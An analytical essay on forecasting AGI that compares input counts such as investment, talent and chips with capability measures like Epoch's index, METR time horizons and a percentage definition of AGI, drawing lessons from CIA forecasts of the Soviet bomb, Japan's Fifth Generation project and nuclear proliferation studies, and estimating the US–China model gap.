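In July 1948 the CIA accepted that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised the number of bombs it expected but kept 1953 as the most probable year for the first, according to the memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. By July 1949 analysts had signs that the Soviets had completed a plant for extracting plutonium. An estimate from that month, held by the National Security Archive, takes the plant into account in its earliest date for a bomb, but suggests that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract.

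Soviet spies had also obtained American designs, which Burr says saved a year or two. Without the designs, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953, so espionage explains only part of the error.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only a few months. That understates the error, even measured from the earliest date in the agency's estimate. Still, the analysts did better than some people who relied on general impressions. War on the Rocks recounts that Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted a Soviet bomb would take 20 years because he doubted that Soviet industry could support the scientists, and that President Truman thought the Soviets would never succeed.

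### Flyorov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had earlier drawn a much better conclusion from a fall in publications. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without anything hitting it. In 1942 Flyorov, now a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through some foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

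He was right, and he had good grounds. Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so American physicists would normally have responded to a discovery like his. According to JF Ptak Science Books, Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific director, said that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The war had disrupted all research, but that would have reduced the number of papers on every subject, not only on fission. If the probability of such a silence was 0.9 with a secret bomb project and 0.2 without one (invented numbers), the likelihood ratio was 4.5, compared with 1.06 for the hypothetical doubling of AI papers considered earlier.

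Flyorov could infer that a project probably existed, but not how far it had got. The first American test was still three years away. His letter was only one of several warnings. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American effort shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by his scientists and spies. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, later complained to secret police chief Lavrenti Beria that the state of the work remained "completely unsatisfactory".

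American analysts could learn much less from Soviet silence, because the Soviet government hid so much that silence on any one subject revealed little. By March 1948, CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the country. Older papers were more helpful. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that a team from RAND, an American research institute, studied Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and judged that Soviet nuclear physics had then been as advanced as any other country's.

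Flyorov's method therefore works only when researchers would normally publish and have few other reasons to stop. AI laboratories that withhold their methods have commercial reasons to do so whether or not AGI is near.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The project's statement, *Aim of the Project*, describes a plan to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. The researchers would use logic programming, which gives a computer facts and rules from which it draws conclusions, and would build a working prototype by the end of the project.

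*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion and the staff at around 100 young engineers. It converts the investment to $416.54 million, which implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of about 250 yen, the same sum would have been about $217 million. An online history, *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West*, calls the Fifth Generation a billion-dollar project. An analyst could therefore have recorded figures almost five times apart for one well-publicised programme, depending on the source and the exchange rate.

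According to the same history, the announcement led Western governments to increase their AI funding significantly. In 1983 the United States began its Strategic Computing Initiative and Britain its Alvey Programme, both partly in response to Japan. Several rich countries committed money to AI within about two years, much of it in reaction to that one announcement. A forecaster who treated each programme as an independent judgement that a breakthrough was near would have counted Japan's optimism several times.

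The computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel reviewed the results in June 1992. His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) estimates that the economic impact so far was close to zero, but he argues that this is the wrong way to judge basic research. On scientific grounds, he credits the project with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and demonstrating enormous gains from parallel processing. He also says the public mistook the project's broader vision for its final targets.

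Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, similarly reply to critics that the project never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. Thayer Watkins, drawing on a 1992 New York Times article, adds that it trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. These defences are reasonable, but they do little to support the forecast that Japan would take the lead in AI.

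Money and staff do not show whether researchers have chosen an approach that will work. The Fifth Generation researchers chose logic programming, but the systems that now lead AI came mostly from training neural networks on large amounts of data. Japan made a similar mistake with high-definition television. Watkins notes that its analogue system was reaching the market after two decades of development, just as some engineers expected digital technology to make it obsolete.

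### Which countries build nuclear weapons

Research on the spread of nuclear weapons offers a more systematic test because it covers many countries. Political scientists have built indices of *nuclear latency*, a country's capacity to build nuclear weapons if it chose to. Sagan (2010) reviews the main indices in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* and finds that they often measured the wrong things.

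Stephen Meyer's 1984 index used ten technical and economic indicators to estimate which countries could build a nuclear bomb. Where he had no direct data, he used substitutes. For nuclear engineers, he checked whether a country had run a research reactor for three years, and for specialists in explosives and electronics, he checked whether it made cars, radios and televisions. By his count, 34 countries could have built a bomb in 1982. Richard Stoll's update raised the number to 48 for 1992, but Stoll assumed that every country could buy uranium.

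A third index, which Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published in 2007, rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001. North Korea had already separated plutonium and would test a nuclear weapon five years later, but it fell short on the indicators for chemical engineers, nitric acid and explosives specialists. Trinidad and Tobago had no uranium and had never run a research reactor. On the same index, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible score, although none could make *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs.

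This happened partly because the index adds its indicators together. A country can't build a bomb without fissile material, but in the index, car production can partly make up for having none. The composite AI indices have the same flaw, since fast broadband can partly offset a lack of chips in a country's score.

Engineers have asked how long a country would need to build a nuclear weapon once it decided to. Sagan describes a 1977 study by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, which estimated one year for nine countries that already had access to fissile material, four years for 15 others that had a reactor, and at least six years for the rest. Of the nine, only South Africa built weapons. North Korea, which also built them, was in the slowest group. These outcomes do not refute the estimates, which assumed a decision to build, but they show that a short lead time is weak evidence of when a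 country will have a bomb.

Even the technical estimates vary widely. Robert Harney and colleagues listed 196 tasks in a first nuclear weapons project and calculated that a crash effort would take five years to produce six weapons. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that only seven of the 18 countries interested in enriching uranium with centrifuges had succeeded, and that production had taken an average of 14 years. Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera", because countries that start from the same point can take very different lengths of time.

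Statistical studies add political variables, such as whether a country faces a military threat or has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, object that researchers seldom know exactly when weapons programmes began or ended and rarely test whether other plausible dates would change their results. They also criticise poor proxies and warn against hastily applying the findings to policy. With so few cases, reclassifying or adding a handful of events can weaken a result, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out.

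Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had identified as important. He checked whether each still mattered when he changed the other variables in the model. He also used *cross-validation*, which means fitting a model to some of the cases and then using it to predict the others. Few of the variables explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved prediction. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, report that he found little predictive ability beyond that of an extremely simple model.

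Countries acquire nuclear weapons so rarely that it is hard to predict more accurately than a simple model. Someone who predicted every year that no country would acquire them would have been right about individual countries well over 99% of the time, but would have missed every country that did.

Forecasters have sometimes done better by studying what governments intend. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80% of the testable assessments were correct, and accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s as analysts learned from their early failures. The record is worse over a longer period. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) finds persistent inaccuracies since the start of the Cold War, mostly because forecasters expected more proliferation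 than occurred. But the CIA expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, so shifting all the forecasts in one direction would not have corrected them.

### Differences between the bomb and AGI

Nobody has a specification for AGI comparable to the one that existed for the atomic bomb by 1945. Physicists knew by then that a bomb could work and roughly what it required: a few kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of enriched uranium, and a design that would bring the material together fast enough.

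A nuclear test also leaves physical evidence. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test five days afterwards, and within three weeks scientists had traced it to a plutonium bomb. Analysts could then see how wrong their forecast had been. The assessments of the 1960s may have improved because events kept showing which ones were mistaken. People who forecast AGI have had no such feedback, and they might disagree about whether it had arrived.

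AGI is harder to define than the technology the CIA was tracking, but progress toward it may be easier to observe. The CIA was trying to follow a secret programme in a closed country, whereas AI laboratories sell access to many of their models, and anyone can test those models as development continues. The analysts' failure with a technology they understood therefore doesn't show that predictions of AGI must be worse.

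Political restraint has so far mattered less in AI than in nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to because of treaties, alliances or the cost, but the leading AI laboratories mostly want to build AGI. Among organisations that are all trying, inputs would therefore probably predict success better than capacity predicted acquisition in the nuclear data, where the link was weak.

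Hindsight also affects the choice of cases. People remember the Soviet estimates and the Fifth Generation project largely because expectations went wrong. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were huge national efforts that succeeded, and a forecaster who judged them by their budgets would have been right. These cases show how input counts can mislead, but finding out how often they do would require listing every large national technology programme when it began and counting how many succeeded.

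### Ruling a country out

Defenders of input counts can also cite the nuclear record. Later research on nuclear latency measured the ability to produce fissile material, the scarce ingredient, instead of general industry. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) measures the capacity to build nuclear bombs by whether a country has plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. It finds that 31 countries developed this capacity between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them acquired weapons, and no other country has. The following figures assume about 190 countries in all.

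| | Acquired weapons | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had the capacity | 10 | 21 |
| Did not have it | 0 | about 159 |

All ten nuclear powers had the capacity to make fissile material, compared with about 12% of other countries, a likelihood ratio of roughly 8.6. The chance that a country acquired weapons at some point is about 5% overall, 32% for countries with the capacity, and zero for those without it. The zero is partly a result of the definition, since a country that makes its own fissile material must have a plant to do so. It is still informative, because a country could in principle have bought or stolen the material.

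The count is therefore very good at ruling countries out but only moderately good at identifying those that will build a bomb. Japan, for example, has had access to fissile material since at least 1977 and has no nuclear weapons. The count also does not predict when any country will build one.

Fissile material also limits how many weapons a country can make. Open Nuclear Network (2026) identifies it as a key factor in the scale and pace of nuclear programmes, including North Korea's. But the United States at times produced more fissile material than its defence plans required, so an estimate based only on supply can overstate how many weapons a government intends to have.

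To rule a country out, an analyst has to know that the input is necessary, how much of it the technology needs and how much the country can get. The CIA was right that a bomb needed uranium, but it underestimated the Soviet supply and treated that estimate as a firm limit.

Computing power is the most plausible equivalent for AGI. A country whose laboratories can use only a few hundred chips is very unlikely to reach AGI first, even if analysts don't know exactly how much computing power it requires. For a country with hundreds of thousands of chips, an analyst would need to know that threshold and account for smuggled and rented chips.

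A limit set by computing power may not last. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed to sustain a chain reaction in a given design, but better algorithms reduce the computation an AI system needs. If they cut it to a third each year, a country with a ninth of the necessary computing power today would have enough in two years without acquiring more chips, provided its laboratories could learn or copy the new methods.

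## Whether inputs are all that can be measured

A shortage of chips may rule a country out, but defenders of national metrics usually want the figures to do more than that. CIW, for instance, describes China and the United States as converging on capability while diverging on "structural indicators that predict long-term leadership". Behind such claims lies an argument that money, people and chips are the only evidence about AGI that anyone can have before it arrives. In full, it goes:

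1. Nobody can observe AGI before it exists.
2. Researchers have no agreed scale of progress toward it.
3. Analysts can count inputs and compare them between countries.
4. An imperfect measure is better than none.
5. Forecasts of AGI should therefore rest on inputs.

The first premise is true but proves little, because nobody can observe an event before it happens. In 1995 no computer had beaten the world chess champion in a match, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their AI textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this prediction as an exception, since most AI forecasts have not been very effective.

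Russell and Norvig could track progress in chess by programs' ratings, without counting programmers or research budgets, because programs and people are rated on the same scale and Kasparov's rating was the level to reach. The defenders' case therefore depends heavily on the second premise, that AGI has no such scale.

### Measurement in 2020

In 2020 that premise looked right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that there were no metrics for progress toward human-level machine intelligence, although researchers were working on some. They were using a *Delphi study* to draw up a research agenda for AI forecasting. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, then see a summary of everyone's answers before giving their final judgements.

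The team invited 32 people, most of whom had experience in economics or technology forecasting. Fifteen answered four open questions, and 12 of them then rated the resulting list of research questions from 1 to 5. They gave the highest importance rating, 4.62, to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, for example with historical data or near-term progress. Using forecasts to inform decision makers scored 4.54, and finding the most effective performance metrics scored 4.26.

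The question of which indicators are most useful scored 4.1. It listed computing power, talent and investment alongside benchmark results, so the rating doesn't show whether the experts preferred inputs to capability measures. Small differences between the ratings also mean little, because only eight people rated the validation question and their scores varied enough to give the average a standard error of about 0.26.

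Developing a broader discipline for measuring AI progress received one of the two lowest ratings for importance, 3.0. The discipline would be modeled on psychometrics, the science of testing human mental abilities, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves thought that psychometric methods did not apply to AI. Yet two of the three main capability measures that researchers have built since borrow from psychometrics.

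### Putting different tests on one scale

Single benchmarks make poor long-term measures because models soon reach the top scores. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now *saturate* within months, meaning the leading models all score too high for the test to separate them. To get around this problem, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents an index that combined nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch.

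The index uses a statistical model similar to *item response theory*, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In the simplest version, an AI model with capability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and a computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the known results. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test. A newer one scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one, and the newest scores 90% on the hard test. If all the questions within a test are equally difficult, the step from 50% to 90% corresponds to 2.2 units of capability. The three models therefore stand at 0, 2.2 and 4.4, although the oldest and the newest never took the same test.

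Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the best score went from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If it had risen 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's 137, it would have reached only about 167 by then. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, so it is too early to say that progress has sped up.

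Unlike the chess ratings, the index has no value that marks the goal, so a forecast that AGI will arrive at 200 points would be a guess. Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as an abstract number, and publishes curves that convert it into the score a model would probably get on each benchmark.

A single score also hides differences between abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an online analysis, splits a similar index into four abilities and adds human baselines. Models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but on "fluid intelligence" they had probably passed only average people, with experts still ahead. If the trend stays linear, models will pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028. Comparing models with people brings the scale closer to what a definition of AGI requires, but the dates are uncertain because four of the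 ten runs of the calculation settled on a second solution that moved them by between a few months and years.

Combining tests does not fix the flaws in them. Developers may train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. Some questions are also faulty, and Stanford HAI gives error rates from 2% to 42% for nine widely used benchmarks. The 42% figure could be much higher than the error rate for the whole test, because the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally refers to only the 50 questions that a program flagged as most suspicious.

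### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

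Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that take people half an hour, 50% of those that take two hours and 20% of those that take eight hours. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. The agent may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks when the overall rate is 50%. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

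METR is running out of tasks hard enough for this measure. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, it needs enough tasks that the agent fails. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. The latest value is therefore best read as "at least 16 hours", and METR could not say how much more. At the time, METR also had no figures for some recent models, including GPT-5.5.

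The results seem fairly stable for shorter tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new software, and most of the new figures fell within the error ranges of the old ones.

But stability does not make the horizon a measure of how close AI is to AGI. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a program can score the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer aims. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A horizon a thousand times shorter than 16 hours would be about one minute. Nobody knows what length would be enough for AGI, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters also found.

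### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale that does have an endpoint. The paper defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, which is close to the definition used here. The scale is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. It covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and measures them with human tests adapted for AI systems. A system that passes every test scores 100% and counts as AGI.

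| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

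The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029, but this assumes that researchers will solve the problems of memory storage, memory retrieval and speed as fast as they solved the others. The systems made no progress on those three, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points.

Memory storage is the ability to keep learning from experience. Developers partly make up for its absence by giving models very long texts to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this too inefficient for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The weakness seems to have persisted after GPT-5. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark that tests learning from experience with a complex board game, and early results suggested that AI systems still struggled with it.

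Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights for their total score would be reasonable. Doubling the weight of memory storage at the expense of the rest would cut GPT-5's score to about 51%. They also warn that a system could score 90% while remembering nothing new, and recommend publishing the whole profile. People grade the tests, so two graders may disagree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this kind of definition with naming its human comparison group precisely, but objects that it leaves open whether answering when prompted is enough.

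The second premise is still true as worded, since researchers do not agree on a scale of progress, but it no longer supports the conclusion. Forecasters can choose among several usable scales, and the lack of agreement is an equally strong objection to measuring inputs, because nobody has agreed how many chips or researchers AGI requires.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers can also use capability measures to compare countries' best models directly, but their estimates seem to conflict. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena in March 2026. A few weeks later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found a gap of about eight months.

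CAISI (2026) tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with the formula given earlier. On the resulting scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To express the lag in months, CAISI found an earlier American model at V4's level, GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

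Saturated tests explain some of the conflict. On three mathematics competitions, V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 because both scored at least 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An average dominated by easy tests would make the two models look nearly equal. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 appeared only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects against choosing them to suit a conclusion.

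A later CAISI study, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found a gap of six months, down from eight. It rated the Chinese model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Part of the narrowing may be artificial, because the second study did not test abstract reasoning, where V4 had trailed badly.

According to NDTV, a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) study that covered only cyber tasks found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

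A model's results in one field can differ greatly from its general ranking. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested its ability to attack a simulated company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. By September, K3 had dropped to ninth on the general index as newer models overtook it.

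The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 3% on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI's comparison puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | People's votes on the answers of each country's top model | March 2026 | 2.7% |
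| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models in five fields | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with US models in four fields | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, via NDTV | Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models on cyber tasks | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, via The Business Times | Top LiveBench scores | September 2026 | 3% |
| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |

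The estimates in months agree reasonably well, but the percentages are much harder to interpret because they depend on how each test spaces out its scores. DeepSeek's best LiveBench score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4, a 3% difference in points earned. If the scores are out of 100, though, DeepSeek lost 14% more points than Anthropic. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of 28%. Newer models and a change in the index's method both contributed to that figure, so the two percentages don't show that the gap grew tenfold in two months.

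Epoch AI has also reported that open-weight models lag closed models by four months. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is easy to mistake for one between countries. The same page puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at eight index points. At the best score's long-run rate of 14 points a year, a rise of eight points would take about seven months, not four. Either the best score has recently been rising faster than that rate, or it rises in jumps that make such conversions unreliable.

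Inputs have been no easier to compare than capabilities, though the disagreements over capabilities lend some support to the third premise, that inputs are easier. Estimates of the American lead in private investment ranged from less than 6:1 to 23:1 depending on the period. Plausible assumptions about chips and algorithms implied that China lagged by anywhere from five months to more than sixteen, while the capability estimates expressed in months range from four to eight.

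### Validation without AGI

Analysts cannot test whether an input count predicts AGI because there is no case of AGI to check it against. They can instead check whether countries or laboratories with more of the input later build more capable systems.

Private investment does badly on this check. American investors put in about nine times as much as Chinese investors in 2023 and 23 times as much in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023. Stanford HAI's Arena chart shows that the lead then shrank and stayed narrow, while CAISI's chart shows a fairly steady lead of around eight months. Neither chart shows the lead growing as the investment gap widened. Delays between spending and results, or copying by Chinese laboratories, could still be hiding a real effect.

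Computing power is a better indicator. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found a strong correlation between the computation used to train AI systems and what the systems could do. The studies compared individual models, so they support counting the chips used in a training run more directly than counting all the chips in a country.

Both checks use capability measures. Defenders of input counts who accept these measures must concede that inputs are not all that can be measured, while those who reject them lose the best evidence that any input matters. Defenders could instead argue from theory that nobody can build AGI without money, staff and chips. That is very likely true, but the nuclear cases showed that identifying a necessary ingredient helps to rule out countries that lack it and does little to predict when the others will succeed.

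Defenders can fairly reply that nobody has validated capability measures against AGI either. Good results at each step would not even guarantee a good result overall. Suppose an input has a correlation of 0.7 with benchmark scores, and benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.7 with closeness to AGI. The correlation between the input and closeness to AGI could then lie anywhere from

0.7 × 0.7 − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02

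to 1. If the input affects AGI only through what the benchmarks measure, it is 0.49. Otherwise, an input could predict the benchmarks well because it helps developers with exactly those skills that have nothing to do with AGI.

Even so, a broad enough capability test samples the outcome itself, which no input measure can do, because AGI is defined by what a system can do. A driving test samples driving in the same way. Psychologists call this *content validity*. A system that passed fair tests of most cognitive tasks at human level would be AGI. A country could accumulate any number of patents or chips without having such a system.

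Tests that are broad and fair enough are hard to make. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a short exam can reveal a lot about them. An AI system's score on one test is a less reliable guide to how it will do on others. Stanford HAI reports that a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got only 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. A benchmark may therefore be a poor sample of an AI system's abilities even if it would be a good sample of a person's.

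### Early notice and secret programmes

Defenders can also reply that inputs, even if they are not the only measure, can give earlier notice than benchmarks, as OpenAI's cloud contract with Oracle did.

Capability measures can also be used to forecast, as in Russell and Norvig's line. But extending a trend works only while the conditions behind it last, and input counts can show that those conditions are changing. For example, capability scores gave no sign of the November 2026 American rule on rented chips, but the loss of those chips was one reason Tom's Hardware suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months. The two kinds of measure work well together here, because tests of Chinese models by CAISI or Epoch AI should show within a year or so whether that was right.

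Measuring inputs is most valuable when outsiders cannot test the system. CAISI's charts include only publicly released models, and METR needs a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased one. A government that trained a powerful model in secret would be unlikely to offer it for testing. But it would still need buildings, electricity, cooling and staff, which satellite images, customs records and recruitment might reveal.

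Inputs are almost all that anyone can measure about a hidden programme, but this evidence would mostly show that a large project exists. An analyst looking at a data centre from above cannot tell whether it is training a new system or running chatbots, much less how capable the system is. A secret project might also use chips that its country already had for other purposes, which would leave the national total unchanged.

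### When a weak measure does harm

The fourth premise is correct for an ideal reasoner, who gives each piece of evidence exactly the weight it deserves and so can expect to do no worse by having more of it. But people often give a precise-looking number too much weight.

In the earlier example, the number of AI papers doubles and the likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the doubling should raise a 30% belief in AGI within five years to 31.2%. A minister who ignored the figure would be wrong by about one percentage point. A minister who took it as strong evidence, with a ratio of 4, would end up at 63%, which is 32 points too high, and would have been much better off without the figure.

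In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sees something similar in American policy. Qian says that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, but that many people in Washington still believe China is catching up or winning. Qian attributes this partly to people mistaking resources for useful capabilities and ambitions for achievements. Some of the evidence comes from conversations on a single trip, so it can't establish how common the mistake is or whether it has changed any decision.

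Those officials might do no better without the counts, because they would probably rely on anecdotes and general impressions, which misled General Groves even more than faulty uranium figures misled the CIA. Capability measures can also mislead. An official who read only the 2.7% figure might conclude that the United States had no lead left to protect.

How useful a measure is depends on the decision it informs. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. A government that accepted this would need an estimate of the lead in months, which China's share of the world's patents does not provide. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 suggested a lead of about eight months and DeepSeek's own figures suggested two, which would allow very different policies.
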